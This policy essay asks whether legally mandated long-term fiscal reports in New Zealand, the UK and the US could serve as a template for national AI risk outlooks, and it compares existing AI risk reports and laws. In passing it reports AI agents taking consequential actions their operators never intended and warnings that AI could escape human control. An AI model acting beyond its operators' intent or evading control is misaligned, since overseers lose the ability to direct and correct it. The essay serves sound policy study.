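# Mandated long-term fiscal reports as a model for national AI risk outlooks

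## What is a long-term fiscal report, and why copy it for AI risk?

A long-term fiscal report is an official projection of a government's spending, revenue and debt over 30 years or more. Some countries legally require a public body to publish one at set intervals. New Zealand is one of them, and its finance ministry, the Treasury, released its latest Long-term Fiscal Statement, *He Tirohanga Mokopuna*, in September 2025. It covers the period to 2065.

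Most of the warning concerned ageing. New Zealand had seven people of working age for every person over 65 in 1965 and has four now. The Treasury projects two by 2065, according to its press release in Scoop's *He Tirohanga Mokopuna* (2025). Most residents over 65 receive a pension funded by general taxation, so the cost grows as the ratio falls. If policy stays as it is, public health spending could rise from 7.1% of gross domestic product (GDP, the yearly output of the economy) to around 10%, and net debt would reach 200% of GDP (Hartwich, *Treasury warning never grows old*, 2025). The government had also run a structural deficit since 2019/20, meaning a shortfall that would persist even in an ordinary year for the economy, so it would have a deficit to close even if the population were not ageing. Any single remedy would have to be drastic. RNZ's *GST at 32 percent, pension age of 72 among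 Treasury solutions* (2025) lists options that include raising the goods and services tax (GST) from 15% to 32% or the pension age from 65 to 72.

According to the New Zealand Treasury's *Half Year Economic and Fiscal Update 2025* (2025), the Public Finance Act 1989 requires the Treasury to publish a set of "stewardship documents", some yearly and others, including the long-term fiscal report, every three or four years. The Treasury must publish them whether or not the cabinet wants it to.

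### Projections, forecasts and the people who make them

The 200% figure for New Zealand's debt in 2065 is a projection, which is a calculation of what follows from stated assumptions. The Treasury presumably does not expect debt to reach that level, since voters or lenders would force a change first. A forecast, by contrast, is a statement of what its author expects to happen, and others can later score it as right or wrong. The UK's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) makes forecasts. One of its original tasks, as a witness reminded the UK Parliament, was to look five years ahead and judge whether the government was on course to meet its own fiscal rules. A document's horizon is the number of years ahead it covers, which is five for that OBR task and 40 for the New Zealand statement.

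The main projection in a long-term report is the baseline, which assumes that current policy continues. A scenario changes one or more of the baseline's assumptions. The baseline depends on how "current policy" is defined. In one scenario in New Zealand Treasury's *Fiscal projections*, day-to-day spending grows at every Budget with prices, wages and population, and no savings offset it, which is close to the method of the 2025 statement. A lower-spending scenario relies on operating allowances, the sums of new money that a government sets aside at each Budget. Either could pass for unchanged policy, since the first continues today's services and the second continues today's promises of restraint, but their results differ widely over 40 years.

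An independent fiscal institution is a public body outside ministers' control that analyses or forecasts the public finances. The OBR is one. According to the Institute for Government, a British think tank, the OBR lays its reports before Parliament, its senior members answer to a committee of MPs, and only a new Act could abolish it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the American equivalent. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director, told the UK Parliament that its whole purpose was to give Congress a source of information independent of the executive. The CBO has more than five times the OBR's staff. New Zealand's Treasury does not fit the definition because it is the government's lead economic adviser. Its 2025 statement was required by law and produced on a regular cycle, but its authors also work for ministers.

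### Why oblige anyone to publish

The Treasury's analysis favours acting early, because changes to pensions or taxes that start sooner cost less overall, disrupt people less and leave incomes higher and tax rates lower in the long run. But a minister who raises the pension age loses votes at the next election, while the people who gain most may still be at school. Hartwich described the political response to the 2025 statement as silence. The National Party, which leads the government, planned to keep the pension age at 65 until 2044, nineteen years after the warning, and then perhaps let it rise slowly to 67. Everyone now in the cabinet will probably have left long before 2044.

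Ministers also have reasons to publish flattering numbers. If they assume slightly higher economic growth, they can cut taxes without finding the money elsewhere. Gemma Tetlow, an economist at the Institute for Government, told UK Parliament that official British forecasts before 2010 had been too optimistic and that the OBR's independent forecasts had countered this.

A legal duty to report requires even a government that would rather say nothing about 2065 to publish a document about it. A fixed cycle stops ministers from waiting for a good year or the week after an election, and lets readers compare each edition with the last. Neither rule does much to prevent overly optimistic assumptions, so the reports also need independent authors, who don't gain from a tax cut or lose their jobs over a gloomy chart. None of this compels anyone to act. The Treasury had been giving the same warning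 about ageing for 20 years, as its own officials and RNZ's *Current government policies not suitable for long-term* (2025) both pointed out, and debt is higher than it once expected.

Independent fiscal scrutiny can lower a government's borrowing costs. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* (2026) applies academic estimates of this effect to the UK's current debt and arrives at a saving of £37–55 billion a year. Countries that set up independent fiscal institutions may be more careful with money in the first place, so the estimate deserves some caution. Still, it suggests that lenders reward governments for honest fiscal numbers. That incentive may be missing if the design is copied for AI risk, because it is hard to think of anyone who would reward a finance minister for honest numbers about AI.

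### The case for an AI counterpart

The counterpart would be an AI risk outlook, a regular national report, required by law, on how AI risks may develop. The argument for one starts from the same problem of timing, since the benefits and investment come now, while the harm from weak controls would come with some later generation of systems. On 30 November 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests the most capable AI systems, published a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. Its directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They saw no reliable evidence that present safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

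The parallel is loose, though, because pension costs take decades to build up, while some AI harms are already here. Burnham told MPs that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A prime minister will notice attacks like these without a legal requirement to report on them. The short-termism argument is stronger for harms that haven't happened yet, such as losing control of a system, and for years when AI is out of the news.

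The second part of the case is access to information. A finance ministry writes its projections from the state's own tax and spending records, but a handful of companies hold the equivalent records for AI. MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to new models before release nor disclosure of incidents. The UK has no law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and most of these systems are developed by firms in the United States and China, outside British legal reach. Other European governments are worse placed. They lack leading AI firms of their own and often rely on outside sources, which makes technical claims harder to assess, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI*. The companies also have strong commercial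 and geopolitical incentives to play risks down, a problem raised at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). A legal duty on a national body would help here only if it came with a right to the data, which most fiscal reports don't need to spell out.

Governments also have a conflict of interest because they both promote AI and oversee it. Britain's minister for AI, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament in one statement that the government was determined to seize the AI opportunity and that AI agents had, over the summer, taken consequential actions their operators never intended. In February, a peer in the House of Lords pressed a minister on testing and regulation just after the minister had reported that the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments in its AI Opportunities Action Plan (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Governments often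 promote industries they oversee, and there is nothing improper in this, but it gives ministers the same sort of interest in an optimistic risk assessment as they have in an optimistic growth forecast.

*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows that government scientists can deliver bad news without a statute. It is a blunt letter from a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, signed by two directors. But the public read it because Burnham had asked the institute to publish it on the day he was calling for international action on AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A prime minister with other plans could have kept it private.

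### No agreed unit, and fast-moving causes

The design may not transfer to AI risk, mainly because AI risk lacks the agreed unit of measurement and slow-moving causes that public finances have.

A long-term fiscal report uses money as its unit, usually as a share of GDP. This lets the Treasury add pensions to hospitals, compare 2025 with 2065, and work out what a pension age of 72 would do to the total. That last step matters most, because it links something a minister can change to a result. AI risks have no common unit for adding up a stolen database, a lost job and a system that escapes its operators' control, and people who try to put probabilities on the worst of them disagree widely. Even if they agreed, the review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker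 judge whether a given action would change that chance. AI risk also has no equivalent of a debt target. The first gaps on the MPs' list for the British framework are missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds.

A 40-year pension projection is worth reading because everyone who will be over 65 in 2065 is already alive. AI forecasts have no comparably fixed starting point. In AISI's tests, which Narayan cited, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the five-month pace held for the three or four years between two New Zealand statements, the tasks would become roughly 150 to 780 times as long. The pace may not hold, but an outlook on the New Zealand cycle could be badly out of date by its last year.

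The doubt is serious, but it is a stronger argument against copying the debt chart than against publishing regularly. The same review of forecasting recommends asking how to prepare for a range of futures and tying changes of plan to observable events, such as AI systems doing more than half of AI research. An outlook built on such markers would not need a common unit, but it would lose the single line on a graph that provides much of what makes a fiscal report hard to dismiss.

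### Proposals so far

The closest direct proposal came from Policy Exchange, a British think tank, in June 2025. In *Government in the Age of Superintelligence*, de Minckwitz (2025), a former Downing Street adviser, argued that the British state is not equipped for the speed and scale of technological change, and that without reform the country would fall behind economically and geopolitically. He called for an Office for Superintelligence modelled on the OBR. The office would give expert guidance to public bodies and audit how well prepared the government is, according to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*. A "superintelligence council" of AI ministers from every department would work alongside it and write rolling five-year and ten-year plans.

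The OBR comparison fits only partly. The OBR mainly produces forecasts and does not advise departments on what to do. Giving guidance and auditing preparedness are different work, and they are hard to combine because an auditor that has told a department how to prepare ends up assessing its own advice. The subject differs too. De Minckwitz worried at least as much about Britain adopting AI too slowly as about AI doing harm, so an audit of preparedness could produce good results while the risks grew.

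Narayan, then a backbench MP and now the AI minister, was among those who endorsed the report. The government has since announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, which looks more like the council than the audit office. Part of the auditing may not need a new body, since European public audit offices have already jointly examined governments' use of AI. EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) found that readiness was uneven and that progress stalled where strategy, funding, skills and controls were developed separately.

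An earlier British plan included a body further removed from ministers. In *Written evidence (RSK0033)* to Parliament, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed three lines of defence, a structure borrowed from industry. The first would be risk units inside departments, and the second would be a deputy national security adviser for extreme risks. The third would be an independent National Extreme Risk Institute to audit and advise. Its subjects would include AI safety, biological security and the electricity grid.

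The closest US equivalent is a Senate bill, S. 2938, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, partly to help Congress judge whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, according to the summary on Congress.wiki. The department would owe Congress a detailed plan for a permanent framework within 360 days and updates at least once a year after that, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. This would be a legal duty on a fixed cycle, shorter than New Zealand's, but an executive department would write the reports. The bill also lacks a common unit for measuring harm, since its definition of an "adverse AI incident" includes serious damage to both labour markets and civil liberties. Senators have been willing to demand reports on AI when the subject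 is a rival. Husted and Warner introduced the US Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* (2026), which would require an assessment of China's strength in AI within 180 days.

By contrast, *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body with no statutory basis. This private foundation, perhaps in Sweden, Switzerland or the Netherlands, would collect developers' answers about who holds control over frontier AI and publish a verdict on each. To pass, an answer would need to give a named person, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has either exercised or independently tested, or admit that neither has happened. Developers could decline to reply. Participants at the risk-modelling workshop were drawn to a larger body, an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that would bring together many independently built models, though they also noted that panel's well-known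 limits as a means of governance.

The simplest option would be to give the job of writing an AI risk outlook to an existing watchdog. In 2025 an MP asked whether the Chancellor would commission an AI impact assessment from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR). Reynolds (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Treasury that the OBR is independent and decides what to publish. She pointed instead to its July 2025 report on fiscal risks, which had noted that faster productivity growth could greatly improve the public finances.

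## What do the laws in New Zealand, the UK and the US require?

Reynolds was right when she told MPs that the OBR decides what to publish. The OBR must report on the public finances every year, but no statute obliges it to look 50 years ahead, as it did in July 2026. New Zealand's law sets a minimum horizon and leaves nearly everything else to the Treasury. The CBO produces the best-known American projections, but no statute specifically requires it to. Legislators who want to copy the "legal duty" for AI will therefore find that these laws require less than the phrase suggests.

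### New Zealand: 40 years ahead, every four years

Under section 26N of New Zealand's *Public Finance Act 1989*, the Treasury must write a long-term fiscal statement at least once every four years, and the finance minister must present it to the House of Representatives. The statement must cover at least 40 consecutive financial years, starting with the year in which the Treasury prepares it. Parliament added the section through a 2004 amendment and has not changed its wording since, although changes to much of the surrounding text took effect in July 2026.

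New Zealand's law sets very few requirements for the statement's content. The Secretary to the Treasury, the department's top official, must sign a declaration that officials applied their "best professional judgements" to the risks and the outlook. The Treasury must also disclose all significant assumptions behind any projections in the statement. The word "any" leaves room for a statement with no projections, although all six editions so far have had them. The declaration in the first edition, the New Zealand Treasury's *New Zealand's Long-Term Fiscal Position* (2006), was two sentences long and signed by John Whitehead, then the Secretary.

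The minister and the Secretary both sign the shorter-term economic and fiscal updates, but the minister does not sign the long-term statement. Officials are therefore responsible for the long-term statement, and Boston and Prebble (2013) make the same point in *The Role and Importance of Long-Term Fiscal Planning*. Section 26N doesn't give the statement a purpose, so the Treasury supplied one. In the New Zealand Treasury's *Treasury releases Statement on the long-term fiscal position*, Whitehead said that the statement was meant to improve public information about the long term.

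The same Act has much tighter rules for the updates. The update published with each Budget must forecast GDP, consumer prices, employment, unemployment and the current account (the balance of the country's trade and income with the rest of the world) over five years. It must also include full forecast financial statements and show how sensitive the totals are to a change in economic conditions. The 40-year statement has no similar requirements. Perhaps legislators wanted the most detail for the years on which voters would judge a government, or doubted that anyone could supply such detail for 2065.

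Because there are so few rules, the editions vary. The 2016 statement made some attempt to judge policy options by their effect on living standards as well as on debt, but New Zealand's Office of the Auditor-General found relatively little such analysis in the 2021 statement. The policy options in the 2025 edition extend to the management of public assets, according to the press release in Scoop. The law did not require the Treasury to include any of them. A reader who wants to know whether an option looks better or worse than it did eight years ago may not find it in both editions.

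*Long-term fiscal choices* (2019), a post on the economics blog Croaking Cassandra, criticises the requirement because the statements cost a lot to produce and the Act sets only a minimum horizon. The blogger had probably thought the requirement a good thing when Parliament passed it, but was much more sceptical fifteen years later. Boston and Prebble defend the duty. They argue that urgent work tends to crowd out long-term thinking, and that although the Treasury could produce long-term projections well before 2004, it or the government published them only from time to time. Prebble worked on the 2013 statement, so she was not a neutral judge, but the record since 2006 supports their point about regular publication.

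The Treasury had planned to publish its statement in March 2020 and had done much of the work by the end of 2019, but Covid delayed it. Missing the four-year limit would have broken the law, so Parliament added a temporary section to the Act that extended the deadline to the end of September 2021 and then repealed itself. The delay was sensible and public, but it also exposed a weakness in the cycle. New Zealand elects a parliament every three years, so a four-year limit allows a whole term to pass without a statement, as happened in the 2017 to 2020 term.

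The minister may publish the statement before presenting it to the House and must put it on a Treasury website as soon as practicable. The Secretary must keep it there for at least five financial years. Section 26N does not require a debate or a reply from the government.

### The UK: an annual duty with no horizon

The UK's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), whose main duty is to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances. The Act does not define sustainability. In *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), the OBR uses its own definition, under which the finances are unsustainable if the state is on course to spend an ever-growing share of national income on interest.

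For each financial year, the OBR must produce at least two sets of forecasts, an assessment of progress towards the government's fiscal target, a check on the accuracy of its past forecasts, and an analysis of sustainability. Every report must explain its main assumptions and the main risks. The OBR otherwise has "complete discretion", provided it works objectively, transparently and impartially. According to the explanatory notes to the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* (2011), it can also report on other matters that affect sustainability. The Act does not specify how many years the sustainability analysis must cover.

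The Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the Treasury writes and the House of Commons must approve, adds some detail. It may include guidance on how and when the OBR does its work, and the OBR must act consistently with that guidance, but the Act forbids the Treasury from using the Charter to set the OBR's methods. The current version, HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), requires an annual sustainability report, which will include long-term projections only "as and when the OBR judges to be appropriate". For the forecasts, the Charter sets a minimum of five years and lists more than a dozen measures of borrowing, debt and spending. As in New Zealand, there are detailed rules for the near future and hardly any for the long term.

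From 2011 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) published long-term projections in a *Fiscal sustainability report*. From 2017 to 2021 its annual sustainability analysis alternated between this report and a *Fiscal risks report*, published every two years, on threats such as recessions. A Charter update in January 2022 gave the OBR more discretion over the content of its annual report, and since July 2022 it has published a single combined one. The OBR explained in its *Overview of the July 2022 Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2022) that it wanted to show how near-term threats and the long-term health of the public finances affect each other. By then, successive shocks had taken debt above 90% of GDP. HM Treasury's *Response to the 2021 Fiscal Risks Report* (2022) confirmed the change and praised the old risk reports as a major contribution.

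Since then the OBR has published long-term projections every second year, and the other editions have focused on particular risks or, in 2025, on the state's assets and debts. The July 2026 report, which runs to 2075-76, was the first since 2018 to deal only with long-term sustainability. The OBR hoped this would address two non-binding recommendations, one from a House of Lords committee to generate more interest in the report and one from an external review to assess sustainability more broadly.

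One rule in the Act does restrict the content. The OBR must have regard to government policy and "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". The Charter adds that it should not comment on the merits of policies. These rules are hard to apply to a 50-year projection, because governments seldom have a policy for 2070. Where the government has set no long-term policy, the Charter leaves the OBR to decide what "unchanged" policy means, as long as it sets out its assumptions openly.

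The OBR's estimate of the fiscal gap depends heavily on what it counts as current policy. Its 2026 baseline assumes that tax thresholds, the income levels at which people start paying each rate, rise with earnings over the long run. To keep debt at 95% of GDP at the end of the projection, the government would then have to improve its budget balance, before interest, by 3.8% of GDP from 2031-32 and maintain that improvement. If the thresholds rise only with prices, growing wages push more income into higher tax bands and the required improvement falls by more than two-thirds, to 1.1% of GDP. The OBR concedes that some readers could see its baseline as inconsistent with medium-term policy, since legislation largely ties the thresholds to inflation. It presents the lower figure as another reading of unchanged policy, which presumably keeps it within the ban on assessing alternative policies.

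The OBR publishes each report, lays it before Parliament and sends the Treasury a copy, so no minister has to present it. The Charter requires the Treasury to respond within a year, and also requires an annual report on risks. Both requirements are easier to change than the 2011 Act, because a government can amend the Charter by publishing any new guidance 28 days ahead and winning a vote in the Commons.

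### The US: projections by custom

The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which created the CBO, does not require the agency's long-term outlook, though it is easy to assume that it does. The National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Long-Term Outlook Underscores the Need for Immediate Fiscal Reform*, for example, introduces the outlook by linking the CBO's annual releases to the Act.

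That Act requires the CBO's director to report to the budget committees of the House and Senate by 15 February each year on fiscal policy for the coming financial year, including alternative levels of revenue and spending. Other provisions call for five-year budget projections and cost estimates for bills approved by committees. None of these duties extends to 30 years. The closest legal basis for the long-term outlook is a clause under which the director sends the committees such further reports as are necessary or appropriate, with no set subject or horizon. A 2009 OECD survey listed no formal obligation for the CBO's long-term projections. The 1974 Act therefore allows the outlook but, contrary to common belief, does not require it.

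No statute requires the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to report on the long term, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists an annual report on long-term budget projections among its regular products. The CBO's job is to inform Congress, which wants the numbers, and this may be enough to keep the report going. New Zealand's Treasury, which works for ministers, had no such audience before 2004.

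Custom does not fix the form of the projections, however. The Congressional Budget Office released its 2026 to 2056 projections as data on 25 February 2026. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Seven Key Takeaways from the Congressional Budget Office's February 25, 2026 Projection* (2026) gives the release's title as "Long-Term Budget Outlook Data 2026-2056". The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists "Long-Term Budget Projections" among the data files for its ten-year outlook, and it reposted that file with updated values on 26 February. Jodey Arrington, chair of the House of Representatives' budget committee, nevertheless called the release a "report" in the House Budget Committee's *Chairman Arrington Statement on CBO Long-Term Budget Outlook* (2026).

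The projections had worsened sharply. Debt reaches 175% of GDP in 2056, according to the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO's Long-Term Outlook*. For 2055 the new figure was 172%, up from 156% in the CBO's March 2025 outlook. The committee, which campaigns for lower deficits, noted that the CBO had stopped updating its data before the Supreme Court ruled that a large set of tariffs was illegal, so its revenue projections were already out of date. No law required the CBO to publish more than a data file, which gives specialists what they need to plot the debt but explains less to everyone else, so readers probably depended more on groups with strong views about deficits.

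The federal government does publish audited long-term projections, but those belong to its annual financial report, which the executive branch prepares.

### What a law on AI would have to spell out

The Treasury, the OBR and the CBO all report debt as a share of GDP in their long-term work, though none of the provisions on long-term reports requires this. Economists had agreed on that measure long before, so New Zealand's legislators could ask for "best professional judgements" and know roughly what they would get. People who study AI risk have no such agreement. Under a clause as short as section 26N, one edition of an AI risk outlook could lawfully be mostly about cyberattacks and the next mostly about jobs, and readers could not tell from them whether either danger had grown.

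The rules for the five-year updates in New Zealand's Act are a better model for AI. The updates must list "specific fiscal risks", which are decisions or events that could affect the budget but are too uncertain to include in the forecast. Since July 2026 the Treasury has had to sort these risks into categories, keep the categories reasonably consistent over time and explain any change to them. For each risk it must give an estimate, as a single amount or a range, or explain why it cannot. It must also say which risks it has dropped since the last update and why. Most of this would work for AI with few changes, and it does not depend on a common unit.

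The Treasury need not publish an estimate if it believes the range is too wide to contribute meaningfully to the forecasts. This exemption would be dangerous to copy, because estimates of the worst AI outcomes differ so much that whoever writes an outlook could use it nearly every time. The law should instead make them publish the range and explain its width. Secrecy is a harder case. New Zealand's ministers may keep a matter out of an update if disclosing it would be likely to harm national security, and the minister then signs a statement accepting responsibility for the omission. An AI outlook would need some such rule, since testers should not publish instructions for an attack. The signed statement is worth keeping because it makes a named person answerable for what is missing.

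An Act that also fixes the indicators may prove too rigid. New Zealand's law required ministers to state the government's own fiscal objectives for total spending, total revenue, the balance between them, total debt and total net worth. Successive governments preferred related measures, such as net debt, because the state's financial assets offset some of what it owes. According to the New Zealand Government's *Short-term intentions and long-term objectives* (2026), the law has allowed ministers to substitute similar measures since July 2026, but they must still cover all five subjects and explain how each substitute resembles the original.

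An AI law could name subjects, such as loss of human control or AI-assisted cyberattacks, and let the outlook's authors choose and defend the measures. A numerical threshold in the law would soon be out of date. AISI found that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, so ordinary products could reach a level that looked alarming when the bill passed by the time the first outlook appears.

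If the list of subjects is in the Act, every change needs a new law, but a minister who controls the list can drop an awkward subject. The British Charter is a workable compromise. The government drafts the guidance, publishes it in advance and needs a vote in the Commons, and the Act stops it from setting the methods. A government with a majority will usually win that vote, but it has to defend the change in public.

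The British ban on assessing alternative policies is harder to judge. It protects the OBR from the charge of taking sides, but a similar ban in an AI outlook would remove what a minister most needs, a comparison of how far different rules or investments would reduce a risk. The CBO has no such ban. It periodically publishes volumes of options for changing federal taxes and spending without recommending any of them. New Zealand's Treasury sets out options too. An AI law could likewise allow options but bar recommendations. The authors would then have to show how they think each policy affects each risk. They may often be unable to do this, and they should tell readers when they can't.

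The OBR's record shows the risk of leaving the balance of subjects open. Between 2018 and 2026 it published no report devoted wholly to the long term, and it took four years to devote a whole edition of the merged report, over which it has the most discretion, to the subject. A pandemic and other shocks gave the OBR good reasons to write about other things, and AI will create many more. If legislators want the slow or unprecedented dangers covered, the law should require a section on them in every edition, or at least in every second one.

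Since October 2024, British law has also required the OBR to respond to some announcements between its scheduled reports. If ministers announce a tax or spending measure worth at least 1% of GDP in any year without an OBR forecast, the OBR must alert the Commons Treasury Committee and publish a costing. An AI law could similarly require an interim report after a serious incident or a jump in AI capability. The British rule exempts temporary emergency measures, but an AI law should not, because a rushed response to an AI incident is one of the things that Parliament would most want examined.

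### The three arrangements compared

| | New Zealand | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | Public Finance Act 1989, section 26N | Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, sections 4 to 8, and the Charter for Budget Responsibility | No specific duty. The 1974 Budget Act requires shorter-term reports |
| Author | Treasury, with the Secretary's signature | OBR | CBO |
| Horizon | At least 40 financial years | None in law; 50 years in 2026 | None in law; 30 years in 2026 |
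| Frequency | At least every four years | A sustainability report every year; long-term projections when the OBR sees fit, in practice every second year | None in law; annual in practice |
| Required content | Declaration of best professional judgement; significant assumptions | Main assumptions and main risks; no assessment of alternative policies | None |
| Route to parliament | Finance minister presents it to the House | OBR lays it before Parliament and sends a copy to the Treasury | None in law; the CBO publishes it |
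| Latest edition | September 2025, to 2065 | July 2026, to 2075-76 | February 2026, to 2056, as data |

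## Which official reports already cover AI risk?

By the end of 2026 several official reports dealt directly with the dangers of AI, but none had all the features that make long-term fiscal reports worth copying. Five tests show what each one lacks: whether a law requires it, whether it appears regularly, whether its authors are independent of both ministers and AI companies, whether it looks ahead, and whether the government must respond to it.

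The OBR's annual sustainability report passes all five tests, but the July 2026 edition deals with AI mainly in a three-page box about taxes. The closest match among reports on catastrophe is a US assessment of global risks that a 2022 law requires every ten years.

### Reports written about AI

No law requires the best-known report, the *International AI Safety Report*. Countries at the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for this shared scientific assessment, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second full edition came out in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel, and the 100 or more contributing experts had full discretion over the content.

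The British government commissioned the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and the report's secretariat sits in AISI, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Nobody seems to have accused ministers of interfering, but a future government could presumably stop paying for the secretariat without repealing any law.

The report does well on regularity. It comes out yearly, with shorter "key updates" between editions, the second of which had appeared by November 2025 (*International AI Safety Report*, 2025). It does less well on the other tests. It mostly brings together current evidence, so it looks ahead only in part, and Australia's Department of Industry notes in *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) that it makes no specific policy recommendations. The lack of recommendations probably makes it easier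 for 29 nations to sit on one panel, but it leaves each of them with nothing specific to accept or reject.

AISI also publishes its own *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which first appeared in December 2025 and draws on the institute's tests of leading models. Its measurements are hard to get elsewhere because few outsiders can test models so closely. But no statute requires the report or sets a date for the next one, and the civil servants who write it work in a department that also promotes AI.

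The UK's National Risk Register has a longer history. The Cabinet Office publishes it as the public version of a classified assessment. It scores emergencies such as floods and terrorist attacks by likelihood and impact, and looks no more than five years ahead. The Cabinet Office treats AI mainly as a chronic risk, meaning a slow pressure that makes other emergencies worse. No statute requires the national register either, although the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 makes local emergency bodies assess risks in their areas.

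California and New York do require official reports by law. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes the largest AI developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 2027, that office must produce a yearly report that combines the incidents and removes identifying details. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will also report every year. Neither state's first report was due before 2027.

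California's report would be an excellent source for an AI risk outlook, as tax records are for a fiscal projection, but it would not be an outlook itself because it counts past incidents. It does have much of what an outlook needs, including a statute, a yearly cycle and, unusually, a right to information from the companies. It also defines catastrophe in numbers, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But a year with no incidents could mean that the safeguards worked, that developers missed something, or that the danger lay in systems no one had yet built.

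The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the law and report to the European Parliament and the member states every four years, with the main review due in 2029. The review covers whether the rules work, which overlaps with how the risks are developing but is a narrower question. The Act also requires companies to assess the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, but most of that material goes to the Commission's AI Office and not to the public.

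South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires a national AI plan every three years, and Japan's 2025 AI law also calls for a government plan. Such plans are forward-looking, but they describe what a government intends to do, and the government has little reason to dwell on how its plan could go wrong.

The table applies the five tests to these reports, as well as to the American assessment and the fiscal reports discussed in the rest of this section.

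| Report | Required by law | Regular | Independent | Looks ahead | Government must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No, a summit mandate | Yearly, with updates | Largely, but with a UK secretariat | Partly | No |
| AISI *Frontier AI Trends Report* | No | No fixed cycle | No, a government body | A little, through measured trends | No |
| UK National Risk Register | No | Every few years | No, the Cabinet Office | Up to five years | No |
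| California's SB 53 incident report | Yes | Yearly from 2027 | Of companies only | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act report | Yes | Yearly, none due yet | Of companies only | A little | No |
| EU AI Act reviews | Yes | Every four years | Of companies only | A little | No |
| South Korea's AI plan | Yes | Every three years | No, the government | Yes, as a plan | No |
| US global catastrophic risk assessment | Yes | Every ten years | In practice, but not by law | 30 years | No |
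| OBR sustainability report | Yes | Yearly | Yes | 50 years in 2026 | Yes |
| CBO budget outlook | In part | Yearly | Yes | 10 years, with 30-year data | No |

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. It covers dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide or kill everyone. The Act's text in *Title 6—Domestic Security* of the US Code lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change as examples. The list does not name AI, but it includes threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies", which the Department of Homeland Security took to include AI when it commissioned the first assessment.

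The Act gives the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which runs disaster relief. They must consult many other officials, including the president's national security adviser and the directors of the FBI and the National Science Foundation. The first report was due by 23 December 2023, and another is due every ten years.

The Act is much more specific about contents than New Zealand's section 26N. Each report must contain:

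- expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
- similar estimates for the most worrying individual threats, where these are "reasonably feasible and credible"
- a list of possible threats, including very unlikely ones
- explanations that a lay reader can follow
- a forecast of whether risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years, and why
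- an account of what limits the assessment, and how research, money or new powers could help
- proposals for better assessment in future, and for legislation where appropriate.

Much of this would suit an AI risk outlook. The requirement to explain what the authors could not assess, and what would help them assess it, is especially useful because Congress can then decide whether to provide that help.

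The duty has weaknesses too. The report goes to four congressional committees, but the section does not require the department to publish it. The law also makes the Secretary, a cabinet member, the report's author. The department chose to hire outsiders for the first edition, but the next Secretary could have officials write the second.

### What RAND concluded about AI

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six threats: AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It was produced by RAND, an American research organisation that runs a federally funded analysis centre for the Department of Homeland Security. It found that the overall risk had been growing and would probably grow further over the coming decade. The risk from AI was unusually hard to estimate because there was little evidence and little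 rigorous modelling. By contrast, the chance of a supereruption can be estimated from the geological record at about one in 15,000 a year.

The Act asks for likelihoods, but Willis and colleagues decided not to make probabilities their main product, partly because the evidence for several of the threats was thin. They doubted that even structured surveys of experts would help with a risk as new as AI. They also argued that a single scale would hide more than it revealed, because the evidence on asteroids is so different in kind from the evidence on AI. Their summary gives the direction in which total risk is moving but does not put a figure on it.

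This is awkward because the Act's exception for estimates that are not "feasible and credible" covers individual threats, not the total. The Act lets the authors explain their limitations, and they did so at length, but Congress asked fairly plainly for a number and didn't get one. Anyone drafting a law on AI should expect the same, because authors who believe that no credible estimate exists will be reluctant to sign one, whatever the statute requires.

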